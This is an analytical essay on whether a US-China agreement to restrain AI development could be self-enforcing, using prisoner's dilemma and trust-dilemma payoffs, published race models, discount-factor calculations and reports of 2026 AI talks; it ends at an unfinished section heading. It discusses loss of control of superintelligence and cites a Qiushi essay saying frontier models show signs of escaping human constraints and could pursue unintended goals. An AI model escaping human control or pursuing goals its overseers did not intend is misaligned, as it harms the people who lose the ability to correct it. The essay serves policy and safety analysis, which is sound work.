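# Self-enforcing agreements and reciprocal AI restraint between the United States and China

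## What makes an agreement self-enforcing, and where the United States and China stand

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps because, given how the other will respond, it is better off keeping the agreement than breaking it. Most contracts don't need this property because courts can enforce them. If a builder takes a deposit and disappears, the customer can sue, and the court can seize the builder's assets. No one can enforce an agreement against the United States or China in this way. Both hold a veto in the United Nations Security Council, so the Council cannot order sanctions against either. Both have nuclear weapons, which rules out compulsion by force, and both economies are so large that any group of countries trying to punish one of them would badly hurt itself.

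A promise between the United States and China to limit AI would last only as long as both wanted to keep it. The case for such a promise starts with the risk that developers could lose control of a very capable system or that attackers could get hold of one. Either country could slow down alone, but it would risk letting the other take the lead. Restraint means deliberately not advancing AI as fast or as far as one could, through a pause, a cap or a ban on certain systems. A breach is any violation of the agreed limit, open or secret.

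The economist Lester Telser gave the idea its standard form in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980). He was thinking of business relationships, such as a supplier and a customer who deal with each other for years without a contract that a court could usefully interpret. Telser defined a self-enforcing agreement as one that stays in force as long as each party believes it is better off continuing than ending it. The parties, rather than an outsider, judge whether a violation took place and how much harm it did. The injured side's only remedy is to end the agreement once it discovers the violation.

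Because each side acts on what it believes about the other, a mistaken suspicion can end an agreement that both were keeping. The only penalty for breaking the agreement is losing its future benefits, so the penalty is small when those benefits are small.

The trade truce between the United States and China is roughly a self-enforcing agreement. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two countries have extended it until 10 January 2027. It seems to hold because each side can hurt the other, the United States with tariffs and controls on chip exports, and China with its hold on rare earths. If Washington raised tariffs, Beijing would know the same day and could respond within the week. An AI agreement would be harder to enforce this way because a training run in a data centre can go unnoticed, and a response that comes a year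 late may have no effect. Still, security agreements can last without an enforcer, as several nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union did for years.

The economist Scott Barrett identified two requirements for a self-enforcing treaty in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and later in the book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Each state must want to join, and each must want to comply once it has joined. Getting states to join is hard for a problem like climate change, because a country that stays out still enjoys the cleaner air that members pay for. In Barrett's 1994 model, treaties with many members could sustain themselves only when the world gained little from full cooperation compared with no cooperation.

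With only two countries, there is no treaty if China stays out, so China cannot benefit from American restraint without restraining itself. Each side's decision to join therefore depends on whether it prefers mutual restraint to an open race. Most of the difficulty then lies in compliance, especially where one side could breach in secret.

### The four payoffs

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the idea of a self-enforcing agreement precise. In the simplest version, the United States and China each choose either to restrain or to race. Treating each country as having a single set of preferences is crude, since its companies, armies and ministries have different aims, but it is enough to show the problem. Each country faces four possible results.

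| Payoff | This side | The other side | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (breaching alone) | races | restrains | 4 |
| C (mutual restraint) | restrains | restrains | 3 |
| R (mutual racing) | races | races | 1 |
| S (restraining alone) | restrains | races | 0 |

Nobody has measured these values. They are there to make the reasoning checkable. (Many textbooks use R for the reward of mutual cooperation; here it stands for racing.)

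An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. In the table, if China restrains, the United States gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is better by one point either way. The same is true for China, so the only equilibrium is for both to race. Each then gets 1, although both would get 3 if both restrained.

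This is the prisoner's dilemma, where T > C > R > S. By Barrett's tests, both countries would gladly join an agreement, since 3 beats 1, but neither would comply with it, since 4 beats 3. Signing a text does not help, because it changes none of the four payoffs.

If T falls from 4 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game changes. T might be lower because a country racing ahead by itself might build something it cannot control, which would make winning worth less than it looks. If China restrains, the United States now gets 3 by restraining and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States still does better by racing, which gets it 1 rather than 0. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both restrain and one in which both race. This is the trust dilemma, also called the stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all keep their posts,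 though any one may run off after a hare. Its defining feature is that C > T. Each side prefers to restrain if it expects the other to restrain, and to race if it expects the other to race.

In a trust dilemma, each country restrains itself only if it is confident enough that the other will too, and we can calculate from the numbers how confident it must be. Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China restraining itself.

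- Restraining is worth 3*p* on average, since it brings 3 if China restrains and 0 if it does not.
- Racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*.

Restraining is the better choice when 3*p* > 1 + *p*, or when *p* is above one half. If the United States put the chance that China will restrain at 40 percent, it would race, even though it would prefer that both sides stop. With T back at 4, racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always one more than the 3*p* from restraining. The United States would then race even if it were certain that China would restrain.

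The two games therefore need different remedies. In a trust dilemma, an agreement is self-enforcing once each side is confident enough that the other will comply, so anything that honestly raises confidence helps, including talks and inspections. In a prisoner's dilemma, confidence alone does not help. Breaking the agreement has to become less rewarding, for example because it would end future cooperation or hurt leaders politically at home. It is disputed which game AI resembles, and Washington and Beijing may not see it the same way.

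### What the two countries could restrain

"Limiting AI" can mean very different promises. One is a cap on the size of training runs, measured in compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI. Training at the frontier takes many chips and a lot of electricity, so a cap can be tied to physical resources. However, a fixed cap becomes less effective over time because algorithms improve, and the same amount of compute produces a stronger model every year.

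Another target is automated AI research, the use of AI systems to design and train their successors. The fear is that AI would advance too fast for governments to react. But the same systems also write ordinary software, so a rule about what they may work on would affect daily work in every laboratory. The two states could also ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every domain. This ban would target the danger most directly, but it is the hardest to turn into a test that an inspector could apply before superintelligence exists.

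The two countries could instead restrict particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. This is the only kind of restriction with a precedent. In Lima in late 2024, presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, written before the talks of September 2026, called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. It is also about the easiest promise to keep, since it is hard to see what either government would gain by letting a machine make the launch decision. A ban on superintelligence would require both to give up what may be the most valuable thing they are competing for, so the temptation to breach, T, could be very large.

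Opinion is divided on where to begin. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for American Progress, called for the September talks to take up the speed of frontier development. A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina called a sweeping framework unrealistic and preferred narrow topics where interests clearly overlap, such as exchanges on safety evaluation and warnings about incidents. The two governments have so far kept to narrow topics.

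### The 2026 dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese diplomats and security officials held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society. Trump and Xi agreed at their May 2026 summit to launch new talks between the governments on AI, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the coming meeting as the first official one in Trump's second term devoted only to AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side.

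China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that the meeting took place in September as part of the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Because the AI talks are part of the trade consultations, a side that walks out of them may put tariff cuts at risk, which gives it a reason to stay. But a dispute over soybeans or chips may also end the AI talks.

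Trump lowered expectations before the Washington summit that followed. He wrote of superintelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The summit ended without limits on development but produced two new arrangements. The two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and would open a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the White House fact sheet cited in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, lists the same two items.

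The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American name for the dialogue wrongly suggests a negotiation over superintelligence in the usual sense. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, as Berkowitz notes, but Xinhua wrote "artificial intelligence" throughout.

Neither arrangement restrains anything. A government gives up almost nothing by joining a warning line, and the line doesn't change the payoffs from racing, so its existence is poor evidence that the two governments could hold to a real limit. Using the line may be harder than setting it up, because a government would have to promptly admit to its main rival that one of its own companies had lost control of a model. Such admissions would matter in a trust dilemma, because each government could learn something about the other from a warning that was hard to give.

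The rules for this remained sparse. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article on what the November talks might cover from the state broadcaster's commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), called for the two sides to define a major risk, to settle which incidents they must report, how fast and with what information, and to set consequences for a side that fails to report. No one close to the talks has come nearer to addressing enforcement in public, but the article did not suggest what the consequences might be. As late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

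Bessent set out the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. The United States and China would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and each would be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a syndicated report of the speech, also reports that Bessent predicted new areas of risk management would follow as the technology advanced, and that he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the agenda contained no commitment to slow AI development.

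Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Afterwards Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported this as an agreement. That is a generous reading, because Trump said in the same interview that the two had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. It says Xi called for more communication and coordination against safety risks, and for AI to stay under human control. Until the guardrails are defined, neither side can break them or accuse the other of doing so.

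Other signals around the meeting were mixed at best. Three days before it, BigGo Finance also reports, the United States further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips. On the day of the meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The phrase "minimum guardrails" is still some movement from the September remark about leaving things exactly where they were, though only in words.

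It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the leaders discussed AI there, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session or a result. Five days after Shenzhen, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should take up next, still described the round as set for November. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

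## What each side gains from racing, restraint and betrayal

Whether the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on whether breaching alone (T) benefits a country more than mutual restraint (C). Several researchers have tried to estimate which is larger by considering what a country might win in an AI race and what the race might destroy. Most assume that each country chooses only once, which leaves out reputation and retaliation but makes the payoffs easier to see.

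### An early model of cutting corners

The approach goes back to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that became a journal article in 2016. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

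If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, then in equilibrium each of *n* teams sets its safety at μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), safety is one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the two teams halve their enmity, safety rises to 1 and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

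In the model, the race is more dangerous when the teams know how capable they are. If each of the two hostile teams learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to go faster. The chance is also 67 percent if each team knows both capabilities, because the stronger one then cuts precautions to stay ahead of a close rival. This result supports inspections that show whether a country is under an agreed limit without showing how close it is to a breakthrough, more than it supports having no inspections, because the teams in the model have no agreement to inspect.

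At full enmity, a team considers defeat as bad as disaster. This assumption is strange because the technology might kill the winner too, and later models don't use it.

### The argument for a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about its own survival. They accept the two assumptions behind the call to race. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, a lead so large that the rival could not counter it even with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this and put survival first. If both assumptions are true, they argue, a race could bring war between great powers, loss of control over the superintelligence, and a concentration of power that would end democracy in the winning country.

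Once these dangers are counted, their text implies payoffs of T = 2, C = 10, R = 1 and S = 0. (Their printed matrix swaps T and S, which contradicts the text.) If *p* is the chance that the rival restrains, restraining is worth 10*p* and racing 1 + *p*, so a country should restrain if *p* is above one in nine. Even poor verification could give that much confidence. This result depends heavily on whether the three dangers really put T so far below C.

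**War.** If a superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear forces, that country would have a reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman think China might see a limited strike, by cyberattack or conventional missiles, as less dangerous than permanent subjection. They consider three situations in which the United States could race without this risk, and find problems with each. China might not have recognised what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely at such a scale. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be close and leave no time for safety.

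Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, but they count on that threat to deter such bids and keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, replies that the threat is not credible, because neither country has the means to carry it out short of using nuclear weapons. Sarah Kreps goes further, arguing in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development could make the nuclear balance more stable.

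War is a plausible danger but a weak basis for estimating the payoffs, because a government would have to attack a nuclear power based on a forecast about an AI system that does not exist yet. If leaders in Washington expect Beijing to hesitate, the danger of war does little to reduce their payoff from betrayal (T).

**Loss of control.** Part of this premise follows from logic alone, since a system that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat its owner's. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage requires a leap in capability too fast for rivals to copy, and that such a fast leap leaves little time to adapt control methods. They take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.

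A government would have to weigh the risk of losing control of superintelligence against the risk that its rival builds it. In one example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers Chinese supremacy and loss of control equally bad, so it builds. If it trusts China to hold back, the 20 percent falls to zero and it prefers restraint.

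This argument works only if victory is worth only slightly more than a secure peace. Suppose the worst case is worth 0, a secure peace 1, and victory 1 + *g*. Racing alone is then worth 0.9(1 + *g*), which is more than 1 once *g* exceeds about 0.11. A government that valued victory 12 percent more than a secure peace would race even if it were certain that China would hold back. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on excluding this case, which they do by assuming that states want security rather than dominance. Some of the people they quote do not share that assumption. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wanted a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority".

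**Concentration of power.** Whoever controlled a superintelligence could dominate foreign countries and also their own, for instance by staging a coup. A race makes this more likely because developers would work fast and in secret, without public oversight. This risk gives citizens a stronger reason to avoid racing than it gives the leaders who make the choice, since those leaders might expect to hold the power themselves. It is also a weaker reason in a one-party state, where power is already concentrated.

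That asymmetry matters because a trust dilemma requires both sides to prefer mutual restraint to betrayal. If the United States had this preference (C > T) but China preferred betrayal (T > C), China would race whatever the United States did. The United States would expect this and race too.

### Putting a number on catastrophe

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to work out how bad losing control of AI would have to be for restraint to be the better choice. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it is worth checking how much the result depends on the model's assumptions. In the model, two countries each either race or pause, and five quantities determine the outcome.

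| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | capability gap between leader and follower | 0 (parity) upwards |
| W | winner's advantage: a country that loses safely gets 1 − W | 0 to 1 |
| C* | cost of losing control, where a safe win is worth 1 | 0 upwards, and it may exceed 1 |
| σ | technological uncertainty, which blurs who will win | above 0 |
| s | safety level | 1 when pausing, 0.85 when racing |

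(The paper's own symbol for the cost is C. The asterisk keeps it apart from the payoff for mutual restraint.) A country's expected payoff is:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C*] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C*]

Here s is the country's own safety level and s′ is its rival's. The first bracket covers the case where the country wins, either safely or with a catastrophe. The second covers the case where the rival wins, which may also end in catastrophe, and both countries then suffer the loss C*.

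If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. At parity this is one half. A country that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds by e^((1 − s)/σ). With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1 the multiplier is e^1.5, or about 4.48, which turns even odds into an 82 percent chance of winning. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), the four payoffs at parity are:

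- T = 0.695 − 0.123C*
- C = 0.5
- R = 0.425 − 0.15C*
- S = 0.182 − 0.123C*

Setting T equal to C gives the first threshold, C* = 1.59, and setting R equal to S gives the second, C* = 8.86. Below the first threshold, racing gives a country the higher payoff whatever its rival does. Between the two, each country does best by copying the other. Above the second, pausing gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does. The last column of the next table shows the results of the confidence test for these payoffs.

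| C* | T | C | R | S | When pausing is the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.572 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.060 | never |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.063 | if the rival's chance of pausing is above 79% |
| 3 | 0.327 | 0.5 | −0.025 | −0.185 | above 48% |
| 6 | −0.041 | 0.5 | −0.475 | −0.553 | above 13% |
| 10 | −0.531 | 0.5 | −1.075 | −1.044 | always |

Roussel and colleagues call the three ranges Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. They also find a fourth "world", Subversion, in which a leader that is far ahead pauses while the follower races to overtake it.

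With W = 1, a safe defeat is worth 0 and a safe win is worth 1, so a C* of 1.6 means that catastrophe is 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would probably put C* well above 1.6. But a government that sees subjection and loss of control as equally bad, as in Katzke and Futerman's example, has a C* of zero and would race.

The thresholds depend heavily on the other numbers. If W falls to 0.7, they drop to about 0.8 and 5.9, so restraint becomes easier. If σ doubles to 0.2, they drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a country less sure that speed will bring victory has less reason to sprint. The 15 percent risk from racing is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimate for extinction alone is often nearer 5 percent. With a 5 percent risk, the first threshold rises to about 2.9. In the model, the safety level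 sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it, but in reality these need not go together.

The meaning of "pause" matters even more. When both countries pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, perfectly safely, and wins. At parity, each has an even chance of winning, so mutual restraint is worth only 0.5. An agreement under which neither country built it might be worth more to both. If each valued a lasting standoff at 0.7 or above, racing alone would not beat it at any C*, since T is at most 0.695. However, no real pause would remove all risk. The model also assumes that somebody always wins, so it does not really account for doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

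Roussel and colleagues list further limitations of their model. Each country acts as a single decision-maker, knows the gap between them and chooses only once, with no option to continue more slowly. The race ends when one side wins, but a real loser might carry on and build its own unsafe system, which would make a safe win less valuable. The model also gives both countries the same C*. If one country's were 1 and the other's 3, the first would race regardless, and mutual racing would again be the only equilibrium.

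Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses a sequence of games to model rivalry between the United States and China over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match skilled people at all kinds of mental work. In the first game, a one-off prisoner's dilemma, cooperation brings the most economic growth, yet the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of striking first, and each addition sharpens the rivalry. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition usually helps cooperation. RAND, which published the paper, has a separate model of that question. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds accumulating risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse and misaligned AI. Like Roussel and colleagues,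 Root finds that shared danger makes restraint possible. But both papers assume the danger, so their agreement is not evidence of how large it is.

### How much would the winner gain?

In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, with the same s and σ, mutual restraint is stable at parity when 1 + C* exceeds about 2.6W. Doubts about the winner's advantage can therefore support restraint as much as fear of catastrophe can.

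*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) raises such doubts. (Dung also co-wrote Roussel's paper.) It suggests that AI may improve in many small steps, with no single step deciding the contest. A country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. Keeping a long lead is hard, because a follower can train models on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. On a five-level scale of security, AI companies generally reach level two or three, while only the top level would keep out the most capable states. A rival that expected to lose might also sabotage the leader's data centres. Armies also still need large numbers of weapons such as drones, which better software cannot produce by itself.

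One objection is that AI might speed up AI research so much that a lead of a few months becomes unbridgeable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such a speed-up would also make it more likely that nobody controls the resulting AI, in which case the leading country could not use its advantage. This is a good reason to expect less from racing, but it does not show that a controlled superintelligence would bring only a small advantage. In the formula, it means a higher chance of catastrophe and the same W.

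They also set out their case as four successive payoff matrices, with numbers meant only to show the order of preference.

| Stage of the argument | T | C | R | S | Confidence needed to restrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | none is enough |
| A race endangers both sides | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | none is enough |
| A decisive advantage is doubtful | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | none is enough |
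| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | above one third |

At the third stage, a side does equally well by racing or restraining if its rival restrains, and better by racing if its rival races. Doubt about the prize has removed the temptation to betray, but neither side yet has a reason to risk restraint. The trust dilemma appears only at the last stage, when the value of mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5. That increase reflects the hoped-for benefits of joint safety research, common rules and a lower risk of war, which are harder to estimate than the dangers of racing.

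The opposite case starts from the same feedback between AI and research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". On this view, AI systems would automate research and most other work, and the leader would turn the resulting wealth and technology into military strength. Eventually it could neutralise its rival's nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a bid for dominance but also think AI could rupture the balance of power.

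Electricity and engines spread gradually and did not give one country global dominance, which supports those who doubt that AI would bring a decisive advantage. Machines that improve their own design might not follow that history, and neither side can settle the question in advance. Faster progress would increase both the gains from winning the race and the risk of losing control of AI. It is therefore inconsistent to assume a decisive advantage when calculating the gains from racing and gradual progress when calculating the risks.

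### What Washington and Beijing say about the danger

Leaders act on the payoffs they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control has been rising since 2023. They cite researchers' warnings, public opinion, new government safety institutes and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order when he returned to office in January 2025, so the trend in Washington is less clear than they suggest.

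The gain from racing that American officials have stated most plainly is primacy. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. In September 2026 Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. His tone has since changed a little. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes him as saying "It may be too super", and as announcing on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails".

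On the same day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China confirms the agreement, it would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear launches to military decisions in general. But it concerns the use of AI in war, not the race to build more capable systems. None of these remarks describes losing control of AI as a greater concern than losing the race.

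Chinese official language about the danger has become much stronger. On 16 November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in it that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan also warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that humans did not intend and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning on 27 November. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September, also names loss of control as a risk, according to the AI governance specialist Nicolas Miailhe in an interview by 张 (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*.

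The analyst Matt Sheehan, whom jacquesthibs cites, thinks the essay contains the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the essay does not propose slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Qing Yuan wants to leave industry room to innovate and would begin cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. The essay also describes AI as reshaping the international balance of power, which suggests that its author sees much to gain from AI as well as great danger. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are moving towards AI that improves itself. Zhipu, a leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports.

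Statements like these are easy to make, and each government has a reason to discount the other's. Qing Yuan blames unilateral export controls for declining trust between the great powers, so an American official could read the warning about human survival as part of a campaign for access to chips. A Chinese official could see Trump's talk of guardrails as an attempt to freeze an American lead. None of the statements includes an offer to hold back if the other side does, which is what each government would most need to hear in a trust dilemma.

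## How future dealings can sustain restraint

If the United States and China play a prisoner's dilemma only once, both race. But they will deal with each other for a long time, and a country that breaks an agreement today may lose the benefits of restraint for years. Game theorists use the term "shadow of the future" for how much later dealings count in a present decision. If they count enough, restraint can be an equilibrium even when T is greater than C.

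### When a breach costs more than it gains

Suppose the two countries play the game every month, with the payoffs T = 4, C = 3 and R = 1 from the first table. Each follows a grim trigger strategy, restraining until it detects a breach and then racing forever. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of payoff received a month from now. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 is worth 2.7 today if it comes next month and 2.43 if it comes the month after.

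A country that keeps the agreement gets C every month, which is worth:

C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ)

A country that breaks it gets T for one month and R from then on:

T + δR + δ²R + … = T + δR/(1 − δ)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR, which rearranges to:

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

With these payoffs, the threshold for δ is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third. At δ = 0.5, keeping the agreement is worth 6 and breaking it is worth 5, so restraint holds. At δ = 0.25, the values are 4 and 4.33, so restraint fails. The threat to race forever is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races (R > S). It is also harsh because one false alarm would end the agreement permanently, which is why milder rules such as tit for tat exist.

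The derivation assumes that the other side discovers a breach after one month. If it takes *k* months, the cheat collects T for all of them before the payoff drops to R. The value of cheating becomes T(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) + δ^k R/(1 − δ), and the same steps lead to:

δ^k ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

At δ = 0.95, the left side stays above one third for 21 months, so an agreement could survive even if cheating went unseen for that long. At δ = 0.80, it falls below one third in the fifth month. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) derives an equivalent condition in continuous time. The delay in that condition includes the time taken to respond as well as to detect the breach, so a government that learns of a breach in month 10 and argues about it until month 20 has a *k* of 20.

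The condition would be harder to meet in a real agreement, because a secret programme leaves the cheat with a head start. The formula gives the cheat a payoff of 1 after discovery, as if the race then started level. If the head start raised that payoff to 2, the threshold would rise to one half, and at δ = 0.95 the tolerable delay before discovery would shrink from 21 months to 13. If it raised the payoff to 3, cheating would be the better choice at every δ below 1.

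The terms may also favour one side. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5 to the United States and 2.5 to China, the threshold would be one sixth for the United States and one half for China. China's higher threshold would limit the agreement's stability. For this reason, Fearon finds, equally powerful states can enforce an even division more easily than a lopsided one.

### What goes into the discount factor

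The discount factor, δ, combines patience with the chance that the game continues. If a government values next month's payoff at 99 percent of this month's, and thinks there is a 96 percent chance that the agreement will still matter by then, its δ is 0.99 × 0.96, or about 0.95.

δ also depends on the length of a period. A monthly δ of 0.95 is 0.54 a year, and a monthly δ of 0.80 is only 0.07 a year. Governments with the lower figure could not sustain an agreement with yearly checks, because 0.07 is far below the required one third. If they checked every three months, δ per period would be 0.51 and restraint would hold. More frequent inspections can therefore make up for considerable impatience.

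Fearon lists elections, unstable governments and domestic pressure to renege among the reasons states discount the future. Trump's term ends in January 2029, while Xi faces no term limit. Beijing has to allow for the American election too, since a new president might drop the agreement regardless of what China had done. The 2024 Geneva talks lapsed after a change of president.

Suppose the handover is twelve months away, δ is 0.95 a month, and a breach today would come to light only at the handover. Cheating for the year gains one extra point a month, worth 9.2 points today. It also forfeits any restraint after the handover, worth 21.6 points today if the next president is certain to keep the agreement. Cheating is therefore the better choice unless the next president is at least 43 percent likely to keep the agreement. If breaches came to light within a month, a 3 percent chance would be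 enough to deter cheating. A change of leader seriously threatens an agreement mainly when detection is slow.

The speed of AI progress bears on δ in a different way. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the research organisation METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert needs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon at a 50 percent success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which are in software. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year and nearly sixty-fold over the 21 months of cheating that the formula tolerates at δ = 0.95. The payoff from cheating could hardly stay at 4 throughout that period, so 21 months is too generous.

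If AI will eventually give one side a decisive advantage, fast progress also lowers the chance that the game continues. The next table assumes that each government values next month's payoff at 99 percent of this month's and that the game has the same chance of ending each month.

| Even odds that the game ends within | Monthly δ | Months of undetected cheating the agreement can bear |
|---|---|---|
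| 10 years | 0.98 | 69 |
| 3 years | 0.97 | 37 |
| 1 year | 0.93 | 16 |
| 6 months | 0.88 | 8 |
| 3 months | 0.79 | 4 |

Even the last row looks manageable, but the calculation assumes that payoffs stop when the game ends and that it doesn't matter who wins. With AI, the largest payoff might come at the end of the game.

### Many equilibria, and the trouble with a last round

Restraint is only one of the equilibria that repetition makes possible. The folk theorem holds that in a repeated game with no known end, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough and each averages more than it could guarantee itself alone. In the monthly game, each country can guarantee itself 1 by always racing. An agreement that lets China race one month in four while the United States always restrains could therefore be an equilibrium. China would average 3.25 and the United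 States 2.25, and both would still prefer this to an open race. Racing for ever also remains an equilibrium, so even patient governments still have to settle on restraint.

Future dealings cannot sustain restraint if both countries know which round is the last. Suppose they know that the game ends after month 24. In month 24 there is no future cooperation to lose, so both race. In month 23, each knows that the other will race next month whatever happens, so restraint now earns nothing later, and both race again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so both race from the start, however patient they are.

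This result is fragile. Fearon notes that small changes to the game, such as the players lacking shared knowledge of the final date, can restore cooperation. In the American handover example, the agreement would have unravelled if it had been certain to end, but with quick detection, a 3 percent chance of its surviving was likewise enough to sustain it.

### If AI ends the game

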